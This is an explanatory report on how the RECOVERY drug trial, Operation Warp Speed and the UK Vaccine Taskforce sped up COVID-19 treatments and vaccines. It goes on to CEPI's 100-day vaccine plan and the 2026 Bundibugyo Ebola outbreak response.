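In March 2020 UKRI and the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds research in British hospitals, gave about £2.1 million to a drug trial at the University of Oxford called RECOVERY. Less than 100 days after drafting their plan, the researchers announced the first treatment shown to reduce deaths from COVID-19. Doctors elsewhere started hundreds of trials in the same months, some just as quickly, but most were too small or too poorly designed to show whether a drug worked.

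### Why random assignment and numbers matter

Doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, so comparing treated patients with untreated ones can be badly misleading. In the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, 29% of patients on ventilators died if they received the drug and 41% if they did not (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). If doctors had instead given it to every patient on a ventilator and to nobody else, about 29% of the treated patients would have died, against 23% of the untreated ones, who were less ill to begin with, so a life-saving drug would have looked harmful. Random assignment avoids this by letting chance decide who gets the drug. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

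Chance also affects who dies, so a trial needs enough patients to distinguish a drug's effect from luck. Suppose 20% of patients die on usual care and a drug cuts this to 15%. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, researchers need 906 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In the randomised trials registered by 3 April 2020, the median planned group size was 134. With groups of that size, about 27 patients would die on usual care and 20 on the drug, on average, and the trial would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the benefit.

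### Nine days from protocol to first patient

Peter Horby, who led RECOVERY with Martin Landray, had run trials during earlier epidemics. He received the World Health Organization's alert about Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and helped Chinese colleagues design trials of two antiviral drugs there. Neither trial settled whether its drug worked. The remdesivir trial stopped after enrolling 237 of its 453 planned patients because Wuhan was running out of cases. Landray told the BMJ, in *RECOVERY trial*, that Ebola researchers had also been too slow, and that the Ebola outbreak had passed by the time everything was in place.

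Horby and Landray's team wrote the protocol on 10 March, submitted it for ethical approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. By 14 May they had enrolled 10,000 patients.

The RECOVERY team kept the work for hospital staff to a minimum. Oxford Population Health, the department that coordinated the trial, describes a two-page information sheet for patients and an online form that took about five minutes. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later, and much of the other information came from existing National Health Service (NHS) records. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, so the team did not need to make dummy pills.

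RECOVERY was a platform trial, like TOGETHER. A doctor ruled out any drug that was unavailable or unsuitable for the patient, and a computer then chose at random between the remaining drugs and usual care alone. Patients on usual care served as the comparison group for more than one drug. The first three comparisons to report add up to over 16,000 patients, although the trial had recruited only 11,303 people by 8 June, when two of the three had closed.

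Much of what the team used already existed. The NIHR's research network had nurses and investigators in hospitals across the country, and two Oxford units routinely ran trials. The design drew on large, simple trials of heart attack treatments run in the 1980s. Three developers wrote the software in 72 hours, though testing took most of a week. On 16 March, England's chief medical officer and the medical director of the NHS in England urged every hospital trust to take part, which a privately funded team could not have arranged.

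Horby also argued for including dexamethasone, a good choice that many specialists would not have made. Most treatment guidelines advised against steroids for COVID-19, but he argued that earlier trials in similar diseases had been too small to settle the matter. This account comes from *RECOVERY Trial* (2021), Oxford's submission to REF 2021, a national assessment that rewards universities for showing impact. Other groups were testing steroids too, and a later analysis of seven trials confirmed the result, so doctors would probably still have learned the answer without Horby, but later.

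### What RECOVERY found

The table shows deaths within 28 days, by the help with breathing that patients were receiving when they joined.

| Breathing support | Dexamethasone | Usual care | Relative death rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
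| Neither | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |

Dexamethasone cut the death rate by about a third for patients on ventilators and a fifth for those on oxygen. After adjustment for age, the absolute reductions were 12.3 and 4.2 percentage points, so doctors had to treat about 8 ventilated patients, or 24 on oxygen, to save one life. Patients receiving neither got no benefit and may have been worse off. The researchers added the age adjustment only after noticing that the dexamethasone group was, by chance, about a year older, but the unadjusted figures lead to the same conclusions.

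A small trial would probably have missed this pattern. With 134 patients on dexamethasone and the same mix of severity, only about 21 would have been on ventilators.

In its first announcement, on 5 June, the team said that hydroxychloroquine did not work. President Trump had promoted this malaria drug, and the FDA had authorised its emergency use in March. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that 421 of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine (27.0%) died within 28 days, compared with 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). Chance could explain that difference. According to the RECOVERY trial's *Development Safety Update Report* (2026), however, the death rates after six months were 33.3% and 30.2%, a gap that chance would produce only about once in 50 times.

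That report lists five treatments that reduced deaths in some patients hospitalised with COVID-19 and ten that showed no conclusive benefit or harm. For some of the ten, such as aspirin and convalescent plasma, the comparison included more than 11,000 patients, so doctors could safely stop using them for patients hospitalised with COVID-19. But the comparison for the antiviral nirmatrelvir-ritonavir included only 137, far too few to show that it doesn't help hospital patients. Even RECOVERY made some uninformative comparisons once there were fewer patients to recruit.

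### How many lives did it save?

The most quoted estimate is that dexamethasone would save 650,000 lives worldwide by the end of 2020. It comes from *Potential health and economic impacts of dexamethasone treatment for patients with COVID-19* (Águas, Mahdi and colleagues, 2021), which projected how many people would catch the virus between July and December, how many would need hospital care, and how many would die with and without the drug. For the UK, it estimated 12,000 lives saved, with a 90% interval from 4,250 to 27,000. The worldwide figure falls to 390,000 if dexamethasone does not help patients who need oxygen but cannot get it.

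These were projections of what the drug could achieve, and Horby and Landray were among the authors. The British figure assumes that every eligible patient would receive it. Hospital records from 42 countries, cited in Oxford's REF submission, show that 70% of ventilated patients and 43% of those on oxygen received steroids in the five months after the announcement. Some doctors had already been prescribing steroids by then. RECOVERY itself therefore probably saved well under 650,000 lives, though the number could still be very large.

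*Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020) used actual British admissions instead. About 6,980 people entered hospital with COVID-19 in the month after the announcement, and applying the trial's results to them gives 260 lives saved. The number is small mainly because that month fell in a summer lull.

By 28 May the trial's independent monitoring committee could see that dexamethasone was reducing deaths overall, but it also saw signs of serious harm in patients who did not need oxygen. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* explains that the committee wanted complete follow-up before any announcement, which came 19 days later. At the admission rates of early June, the method used above suggests that this wait may have caused about 300 more deaths in Britain. Waiting was still reasonable, because a premature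 announcement could have led doctors to give the drug to patients it might harm.

Knowlson and Torgerson also point out that RECOVERY enrolled only 10% to 15% of eligible patients, with individual hospitals ranging from 3% to 80%. They calculate that if every hospital had enrolled 50%, the team could have announced its result on 9 April and saved 2,880 more people. That date is too early, because the first patient joined on 19 March and nobody would have completed 28 days of follow-up by then. A result around the end of April would have been possible and would still have saved many lives. Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* that two extra research nurses per hospital would have been worth the money, but they rely on the same date, so they overestimate the benefit.

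### Hundreds of trials, few answers

Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official who led the work on treatments for Operation Warp Speed, had FDA scientists review COVID-19 drug trials. PharmTech (2021) reports her as saying that only 5% of more than 400 trials worldwide were randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer. In Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*, she said that about 6% of trial arms would produce "actionable data". The two percentages measure slightly different things, because a trial can have several arms, each a group of patients assigned to one treatment.

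In *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) give a more generous figure. They examined 500 trials that started in the first half of 2020 and judged 30% of those they could fully assess to be informative. But their standard is odd for a pandemic. They required blinding, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, so RECOVERY would have failed. Of the 118 later-stage trials they marked down for poor design, 110 lacked blinding. Blinding matters a great deal when patients report their own symptoms, but much less when researchers count deaths. Hutchinson and colleagues also did not check whether each trial had planned for enough patients, one of Woodcock's main concerns.

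Patients and effort were plentiful. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* counted 562 randomised trials registered by 8 June 2020, of which 132 tested hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine. The median trial in Hutchinson's sample planned to enrol 180 people. At that size, the 132 trials would have needed almost 24,000 patients, five times as many as RECOVERY used to determine whether hydroxychloroquine helped people in hospital.

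Running many small trials also produces false hope. If a drug does nothing, about one trial in 40 will show a statistically significant benefit by chance, so 132 trials would produce about three such results. Researchers can reduce this problem by pooling results, but many teams measured different outcomes, which makes pooling harder.

Woodcock called the American situation "starvation in the midst of plenty". Trials at major medical centres competed for the same patients, while many sick people elsewhere had no trial to join. She later mentioned bureaucracy and a lack of support for community hospitals, according to Pink Sheet's *Operation Warp Speed Had Trouble Enrolling Patients In COVID-19 Therapeutic Research*. Britain had a national health service and officials who told hospitals which trial to join first.

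### Slow approval in American universities

Very few of the American drug trials that Fast Grants funded ever took place, which disappointed its founders. They wrote in Future that the usual cause was delay by institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people, and by similar university offices. Laboratory safety departments were often slow too. More than a year into the pandemic, by the founders' count, researchers had completed American trials of only ten COVID-19 drugs.

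The founders did not say how many trials they had funded or how long the boards took, so it is hard to judge how much the boards were to blame. RECOVERY shows that ethical review can be quick. One ethics committee and the national medicines regulator approved the protocol, and the first patient joined six days after the team submitted it. Doctors already knew the drugs' side effects, which made the review easier than usual, but the same was true of the Fast Grants trials.

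Faster boards would have removed the bottleneck for those trials, but perhaps not for American research as a whole. If they had all started, they would have competed for patients with hundreds of others, and some would probably have been too small to be useful. A rapid funder could have avoided this by paying hospitals to join a large trial that was already running.

### Keeping a trial network ready

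RECOVERY never closed and now tests treatments for influenza and other pneumonia in the UK and 14 other countries, so its staff get regular practice with real patients. In November 2025, when influenza arrived early, the organisers asked hospitals to prepare to recruit several patients a day and told them where to find extra staff, according to the RECOVERY trial's *Information for site staff in the UK* (2026). The trial's first money came from the British government, and later funds came from the Wellcome Trust and Flu Lab, an American charity.

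But recruitment is very slow without an emergency. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 1,812 people with pneumonia joined the trial's new test of dexamethasone, or about 68 a month. In the spring of 2020, RECOVERY recruited 68 people every 12 hours. Only about 5% of the pneumonia patients have died, so the trial would need roughly 13,500 patients to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in deaths. At the current rate, that would take another 14 years. In normal times, the network is more useful for keeping staff, software and agreements in working order than for getting answers quickly.

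Such a network can exist before a pandemic. REMAP-CAP, an international platform trial for pneumonia, started in 2016, according to ctis.eu's *Randomized, Embedded, Multifactorial Adaptive Platform trial for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (REMAP-CAP)*, and added COVID-19 treatments in 2020. In 2026 its researchers reported that critically ill influenza patients were more likely to die if they received oseltamivir, an antiviral that governments have stockpiled for pandemics.

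The comparison had only 443 patients, so the apparent harm may not be real. RECOVERY's monitoring committee reviewed it alongside the trial's own data and saw "no cogent reason" to change the trial (Sandercock 2026, *RECOVERY trial DMC report*). Doctors have given oseltamivir to hospital patients for decades, yet by March 2026 RECOVERY had enrolled only 456 people to test whether it helps.

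## Vaccines: Operation Warp Speed and the UK Vaccine Taskforce

Developing a vaccine and getting it to the public usually takes at least ten years. In 2020 regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. The American and British governments each set up a new body to speed up the work, put an industry insider in a leading role and committed billions to products that might fail. Both also relied on research that began long before the pandemic.

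### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between HHS and the Department of Defense. The goal was to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Companies normally develop a vaccine one step at a time, because each step costs more than the last and its results help them decide whether to pay for the next. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the companies in the programme combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and started large-scale manufacturing during the trials.

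This put more money at risk, but the companies did not skip the main safety steps. Each tested its vaccine on a small group before starting a large trial. The first two vaccines were about 95% effective in trials, and the FDA authorised them after researchers had monitored participants for about two months.

The programme backed six candidates of three types, with two companies for each type:

- Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. It prompts the patient's own cells to make a piece of the virus.
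- AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions.
- Novavax and Sanofi-GSK injected the protein itself, an older method.

No regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine. Officials chose candidates that could enter large trials by November 2020 and whose makers could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

The government also agreed to buy doses in advance. According to GAO, the production contracts for all six candidates date from between July and November 2020, before the FDA had authorised any of them. A purchase guarantee gives a company a buyer if its vaccine works, but the company bears the loss if the vaccine fails. When a government pays for trials or factories upfront, taxpayers bear that loss. Pfizer took only the purchase guarantee from the United States, while Moderna also relied heavily on American money for development.

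The two departments mostly used powers they already had. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory construction, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. Officials used the Defense Production Act to put 18 of the vaccine companies' supply contracts ahead of other orders. By the end of 2020 the departments had committed about $13 billion, including $8.8 billion through "other transaction" agreements, the flexible contracts that the NIH also used.

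The first doses arrived on time, but by 31 January 2021 the companies had released only 63.7 million, about a fifth of the 300 million. Production had become the bottleneck. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had taken a week to arrive before the pandemic.

### The British portfolio

The UK was a much smaller customer, with about 30 million people in its priority groups. Its business department set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. The taskforce started with about 190 candidate vaccines worldwide and first ruled out those that could not begin human trials that year, which left about 50. By mid-November it had outline deals for seven.

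The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) gives the fullest account of the costs. By 8 December the UK government had signed five contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, or about £11 a dose. It had agreed to pay £914 million of this before any regulator approved a vaccine. Only one contract provided for a full refund if the vaccine failed, and two provided for no refund. The government also agreed to cover some of the companies' legal liability for side effects, with no upper limit in four of the five contracts. It expected to spend up to £11.7 billion in total, including distribution in England and aid to other countries.

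| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Moderna designs its vaccine within two days of the sequence's release |
| March 2020 | British government agrees to fund trials of Oxford's vaccine |
| 17 April 2020 | UK launches the Vaccine Taskforce |
| 15 May 2020 | United States announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 17 May 2020 | UK agrees its first deal, for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine |
| July 2020 | UK reaches an outline deal with Pfizer and BioNTech |
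| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their trial result |
| 2 December 2020 | British regulator authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| 8 December 2020 | UK starts vaccinating |
| 14 December 2020 | United States starts vaccinating |

### Why pay for factories before the results?

The UK Vaccine Taskforce's business case assumed that any one candidate had a 5% to 10% chance of proving safe and effective, according to the government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). At those odds, most factories built before the trial results would never make a useful dose. An example using the same odds and invented costs shows that building them can still be a good investment.

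If a government backs seven vaccine candidates, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. A factory costs £200 million and takes three months to build.

- Build all seven now: £1,400 million
- Wait, and build one only if a vaccine works: 0.52 × £200 million = £104 million on average

Building early costs about £1.3 billion more. It brings the vaccine three months sooner, but only in the 52% of cases where a vaccine works. It therefore pays if those three months are worth more than £1.3 billion ÷ 0.52, or about £2.5 billion, which is roughly £830 million a month. The British economy normally produced over £180 billion a month, so a vaccine that raised output by 0.5% would justify the cost even without counting the lives saved. If each candidate had only a 5% chance of working, the required gain would still be under 1% of output.

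The example treats the candidates as independent, but they were not. All the Warp Speed vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein it uses to enter cells. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the spike was a bad target and every candidate would fail, and that otherwise each had a 20% chance of success. Each candidate's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success drops from 52% to 40%. Backing several types of vaccine protects against the failure of one technology, but not against a shared mistake about the target.

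The British regulator eventually approved all seven vaccines in the Taskforce's portfolio. If each had had an independent 10% chance, the probability of that would have been one in ten million. The Taskforce had picked strong candidates, but its estimate must also have been too pessimistic, partly because the spike protein was an excellent target. But approval often came too late to matter. The UK relied on three of the vaccines for its main campaign, and the regulator did not approve Sanofi-GSK's until December 2022.

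British spending on factories had mixed results, and it brought results much faster at a plant that already had trained staff. The Taskforce paid for new equipment at that plant, Oxford Biomedica, which made about 76 million of the 100 million AstraZeneca doses the UK ordered. It also spent £127 million on a centre in Essex that it never needed for COVID-19 vaccines. Another £93 million was supposed to open a national vaccine centre a year early, but by August 2020 officials expected to gain only two or three months.

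### What Slaoui and Bingham did

Collison advised governments to find the right expert for each problem and gave Moncef Slaoui as an example. Slaoui had run vaccines at the drug company GSK and been a director of Moderna. As Warp Speed's chief adviser, he helped choose the technologies and set the criteria for candidate vaccines, while an army general, Gustave Perna, ran operations. The two departments awarded the contracts, so Slaoui depended on officials who could commit money and give his programme priority over others.

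Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had invested in biotechnology for 30 years, chaired the British Taskforce from May to December 2020. In her *First Witness Statement* (2025) to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she says there was no open selection and that she believes Boris Johnson, the prime minister, largely chose her himself. She accepted on several conditions, including a direct line to Johnson, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. She told an Inquiry hearing that she had expected ministers and officials to interfere if she didn't have his authority, because the business and health departments were at odds. The government later used her Taskforce as a model for its AI taskforce.

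Bingham set the strategy and recruited the industry experts, but she could not commit public money herself, and a panel of four ministers approved every vaccine contract. The Treasury raised the limit on investments the business department could approve itself from £70 million to £150 million, and the department cut its own review of larger ones from four weeks to between seven and nine days. It had used a similar shortcut for projects related to leaving the EU. With the prime minister's support, existing departments could move quickly.

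Some of Bingham's decisions probably made a difference. When she arrived, officials had asked a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines to recommend which ones to buy. She gave the job to her own experts instead. She approached BioNTech through an executive whose previous company she had backed. In July, Pfizer and BioNTech warned that the Trump administration planned to requisition their supply, and gave the UK 24 hours to agree legal terms that would protect its order. Her team met the deadline because officials had already worked out the likely liabilities.

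This is her own account, and other people had made several of the most important decisions before she took over. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had proposed a separate vaccine team and seen the promise of mRNA. Oxford and AstraZeneca had agreed their partnership in April. The UK also started vaccinating early partly because its regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine before any other Western regulator did. If the government had appointed another experienced biotechnology investor, the UK would probably still have had vaccines that winter, though perhaps fewer doses.

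The British programme for COVID-19 drugs is roughly comparable to the vaccine programme. In closing submissions to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in January 2025, one speaker said the drugs programme was slower and more bureaucratic, and had failed people with weak immune systems, who could not rely on vaccines. Those submissions praised Bingham but stressed that the vaccine programme had received the highest priority, independence and funding, and it is impossible to know how well she would have done without these advantages.

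### Conflicts of interest and the auditors

People who know an industry well enough to run such a programme usually have financial or personal ties to it. Slaoui was exempt from the disclosure rules for federal employees because he worked as a contractor, for a nominal $1. He left Moderna's board and sold his Moderna stake, but he kept his GSK shares while the government backed the vaccine GSK was developing with Sanofi. Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, called this a conflict of interest. GAO's 2021 report covered the vaccines' technology and manufacturing, so it does not settle whether Slaoui had a conflict.

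Bingham's husband was a Treasury minister, and she had known Johnson since university. Officials reviewed her interests before her appointment, and she gave up two outside positions. Her firm agreed not to invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies. It also barred a listed fund it managed from trading vaccine shares until a year after she left the role, although this could have cost the fund's investors money.

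Criticism grew in late 2020, when the press reported that the Taskforce was paying £670,000 for public relations consultants. Bingham reportedly insisted on hiring them despite concerns that they duplicated officials' work (Civil Service World, *Vaccine task force signs £670,000 deal for PR consultants*). The Independent reported that Darren Jones, the Labour chair of the business select committee, called for her dismissal over a "gross conflict of interest and misuse of public funds". Alok Sharma, the business secretary, replied that the Taskforce had done a brilliant job, which addressed neither complaint.

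Most of the National Audit Office's key findings in December 2020 concerned costs, contracts, manufacturing and plans for distributing the vaccines, but a few dealt with accountability. Bingham set the Taskforce's direction but was not accountable to either department, and the government did not settle the exact duties of the official responsible for the Taskforce's performance until November. Public Health England complained that the Taskforce's senior groups did not always include people with experience of delivering vaccines. The key findings did not include a conflict of interest, and the auditors did not assess value for money.

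They also found that the Taskforce had assessed the vaccines without a common scoring system, which made its choices harder to compare. Officials said this was unavoidable because information about each vaccine arrived at a different time. That is a fair defence, but written scores would have been useful because Bingham had sold companies to both AstraZeneca and Pfizer, and Pfizer had invested in a fund her firm managed. Her contacts helped the UK get vaccines, but they gave outsiders good reason to want a clear record of how the Taskforce had chosen the vaccines.

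Bingham wrote to the head of the National Audit Office that the audit had obstructed the Taskforce at a crucial time and that the auditors lacked specialist skills. She had already asked Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK, for an independent review, and he strongly endorsed her team in July 2020. He became the Taskforce's chair the following year. Sykes's expertise was useful, but his review could not replace an outside audit because Bingham had chosen him herself.

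### What scientists had already prepared

A coronavirus's spike protein changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognise the earlier shape. While working on MERS, researchers including Jason McLellan and Kizzmekia Corbett found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids kept it in the earlier shape. They could make the same change to the new coronavirus's spike as soon as they had the virus's genetic sequence. The founders of Fast Grants wrote in Future that the NIH had funded this work through three grants at the University of Texas at Austin before 2020. Moderna and BioNTech both used the stabilised spike.

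Oxford's vaccine used an unmodified spike protein and still worked, so the stabilised version was not essential to every vaccine. Stabilising the spike may have made the mRNA vaccines more effective, but they differ from Oxford's in too many other ways for a direct comparison to show this.

The mRNA technology was much older. Cells tend to treat injected RNA as a sign of infection, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to the molecule greatly reduced this reaction. Other researchers developed tiny fat particles to carry the RNA into cells. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine with a stabilised spike, but without the chemical change. It withdrew the vaccine in 2021 after disappointing trial results, to which newer variants may also have contributed.

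In his interview with Patel, Collison noted that the NIH had rejected Karikó's applications for funding. But the NIH had also supported the spike research, so its record is a better argument for having several kinds of funder than for replacing the NIH. Private investors also took large risks on Moderna, which had raised over $3 billion in about a decade without getting a product approved.

Companies also adapted work on other diseases. Pfizer and BioNTech had formed their partnership in 2018 to develop influenza vaccines. Janssen used the technology from its Ebola vaccine, and Sanofi used the technology from one of its seasonal influenza vaccines.

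The British government had made much less use of this research in its own planning. Bingham saw no sign of a plan for developing a vaccine against an unknown disease. Alexandra Jones, the official who first led the Taskforce, confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that before the pandemic the UK had limited vaccine manufacturing and no capacity for mRNA vaccines.

### Foresight, general capacity or luck?

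The spike research showed foresight, as scientists studied coronaviruses because SARS and MERS had shown that the family was dangerous. What they learned about one coronavirus's spike applied to another's, so they did not need to predict which coronavirus would come next. The research falls between specific preparation and general capacity because it was useful against several possible coronaviruses but would have been of little use against a new influenza virus.

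The mRNA research is a better example of general capacity. Many of the scientists behind it wanted to treat cancer, and the method can work against any virus for which researchers know a good target. The American government has since cut its support for mRNA vaccines.

Luck also mattered, because the new virus came from a family with a well-studied target, and vaccines aimed at that target gave strong protection. Researchers have worked on HIV for four decades without producing an effective vaccine, and billions of dollars in advance orders would not have solved that problem in 2020. Hallett warned in her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* that vaccines may not work against every pathogen and that an effective one may take years to develop. She recommended an expert panel to oversee the UK's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs.

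Patel's emphasis on people and new institutions therefore describes only the last stage of the work. Warp Speed and the Taskforce made doses available sooner by spending money before the results were in, which was possible only because companies had vaccine candidates worth buying within weeks of the virus's appearance.

### How many lives did vaccines save?

The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that vaccination had prevented up to 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021. Hallett cites a study that estimated vaccination had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or older in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. England has about ten times Scotland's population, but its estimate is about eighteen times as large, which suggests that the method is sensitive to its assumptions.

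The global estimates differ even more. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 185 countries between December 2020 and December 2021. The figure rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths to account for COVID-19 deaths that countries had not recorded. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccines had saved only 2.5 million lives worldwide (range 1.4 million to 4 million) from the start of vaccination to October 2024.

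The two groups made different assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson's group modelled how the virus would have spread, so its total includes people protected by other people's vaccinations. It did not allow for governments and individuals becoming more cautious as deaths rose, which probably makes the estimate too high. Ioannidis's group used a simpler calculation based on the number of people infected, the risk of death at each age and the protection from vaccination, without modelling how vaccines slowed the spread. It also assumed lower death rates and less protection than many other researchers had found.

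Because these factors multiply, modest disagreements can produce very different totals. Suppose one analyst assumes that 0.5% of infected people die, that 80% of them would have been vaccinated in time and that vaccines prevent 90% of deaths. Another assumes 0.25%, 50% and 60%. For the same number of infections, the first analyst's estimate is almost five times the second's.

Ioannidis's worldwide total seems too low given the English figures. If vaccines saved 450,000 lives in England, then a country with less than 1% of the world's population would account for 18% of his total. England has an older population than most countries and vaccinated early, but that probably doesn't explain so large a share. The English estimate could also be too high.

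Companies would presumably have produced vaccines without Warp Speed or the Taskforce, only later, so none of these figures measures what the two programmes achieved. That depends on how many lives each month of extra speed saved. Averaged over the periods they cover, Ioannidis's estimate is about 55,000 lives a month and Watson's is between 1.2 and 1.7 million. The actual number saved by having vaccines a month sooner would depend on how fast the virus was spreading and how many doses were ready.

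## Biological risk since COVID-19

If getting a vaccine a month sooner can save tens of thousands of lives, it is worth trying to develop vaccines even faster. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants the world to be able to produce one within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The plan mostly builds general capacity, so it does not depend on predicting which virus will cause the next pandemic. In December 2024, by contrast, a group of scientists warned about a single danger, mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

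### A vaccine in 100 days

Pfizer and BioNTech needed 326 days to get from the coronavirus's genetic sequence to their first authorisation. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) estimates that a developer who combined all the best practices of 2020 could have done it in 250 to 300 days. Going much faster would require regulators to accept a different kind of evidence.

In 2020 regulators waited for large trials to show that vaccinated people fell ill less often. Under the 100-day plan, developers would take about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype vaccine and eight to test it in a growing number of volunteers. Regulators would then take a week to authorise it for the people at highest risk, based on the immune response it produced. Proof that it prevents disease would come later. A strong immune response does not guarantee protection, and CEPI accepts that the plan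 should go ahead only with the right safeguards.

CEPI's *What will it take?* overstates the benefit of a 100-day COVID-19 vaccine when it claims that the vaccine would have arrived when the world had just over 2 million recorded cases, instead of almost 70 million. Few countries were testing widely in April 2020, so the true number of infections was far higher than the recorded number, and an authorised vaccine protects nobody until factories have made it. Operation Warp Speed paid for factories months in advance and still ran short of doses.

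The plan requires five things to exist before an outbreak. A 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks, tested all five. The table draws mainly on CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026).

| Needed beforehand | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prototype vaccines for related viruses | Useful designs from other Ebola viruses, but little data on Bundibugyo |
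| Trial sites and procedures | Research networks active within three days, first volunteers vaccinated ten weeks into the emergency |
| Quick measures of immune response | Still missing |
| Factories on standby | Ready for two vaccine technologies |
| Early detection | Virus spread for about two months unnoticed |

CEPI raises money by arguing for preparedness, so it has an interest in blaming delays on a lack of preparedness. But it is frank about the gaps, and most of the dates are easy to check.

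### The Bundibugyo outbreak

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola virus on 15 May 2026. By 29 November it had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases, including 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). The only larger Ebola outbreak was the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

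The worst delay came before anyone knew there was an outbreak. A World Health Organization (WHO) official quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) said the virus had circulated for "a couple months" by the time a laboratory identified it. The usual frontline test, GeneXpert, detects the Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo, according to *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors progress towards the 100-day target. Early samples therefore tested negative, and later ones had to be sent from Ituri province to the capital, Kinshasa.

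This resembled the British mistake of preparing for influenza. Congo had a test and a vaccine for the Ebola virus it knew best, and the test did harm by giving false reassurance. Officials already had 246 suspected cases when they announced the outbreak, which Think Global Health (2026) calculates was five times the size of the West African epidemic when it became public.

Critics blamed American aid cuts, including the closure of the US Agency for International Development, for weakening disease surveillance. The cuts may well have contributed, but the gap in the test, the distance to Kinshasa and the fighting in Ituri would have caused delays anyway. Nobody has yet shown how much of the delay each caused.

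Confirmed cases rose from 321 on 1 June to 12,366 on 29 November, doubling about every 34 days on average. If cases had grown at the same rate before May, a response that began two months earlier would have faced an outbreak less than a third as large. This estimate is rough because wider testing also raises the count.

The response sped up after detection. The table counts days from WHO's declaration of an international emergency, which is also when IPPS starts its 100-day count.

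| Date in 2026 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | WHO hears of a suspected outbreak | −12 |
| 17 May | WHO declares an emergency | 0 |
| About 24 July | First volunteer receives Oxford's vaccine | 68 |
| 4 August | First volunteers receive Moderna's vaccine | 79 |
| 25 August | No authorised Bundibugyo vaccine | 100 |
| October | Efficacy trial starts with an existing Ebola vaccine | 137 to 167 |
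| 30 November | Oxford's vaccine joins the efficacy trial | 197 |

WHO took 138 days from the first report to declare an emergency in West Africa, compared with 12 days for Bundibugyo. Researchers also took more than twice as long to vaccinate their first volunteer against the West African virus, even though vaccines against it were already in early development, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* by Lurie and Kelland (2026), who both work for CEPI.

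Much of the improvement came from technology already used for COVID-19. Oxford used the same method as for its AstraZeneca vaccine, and the Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in 14 days. CEPI awarded its first contracts within two weeks of the emergency, as fast as many rapid grants. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses by late November, so production was no longer the bottleneck.

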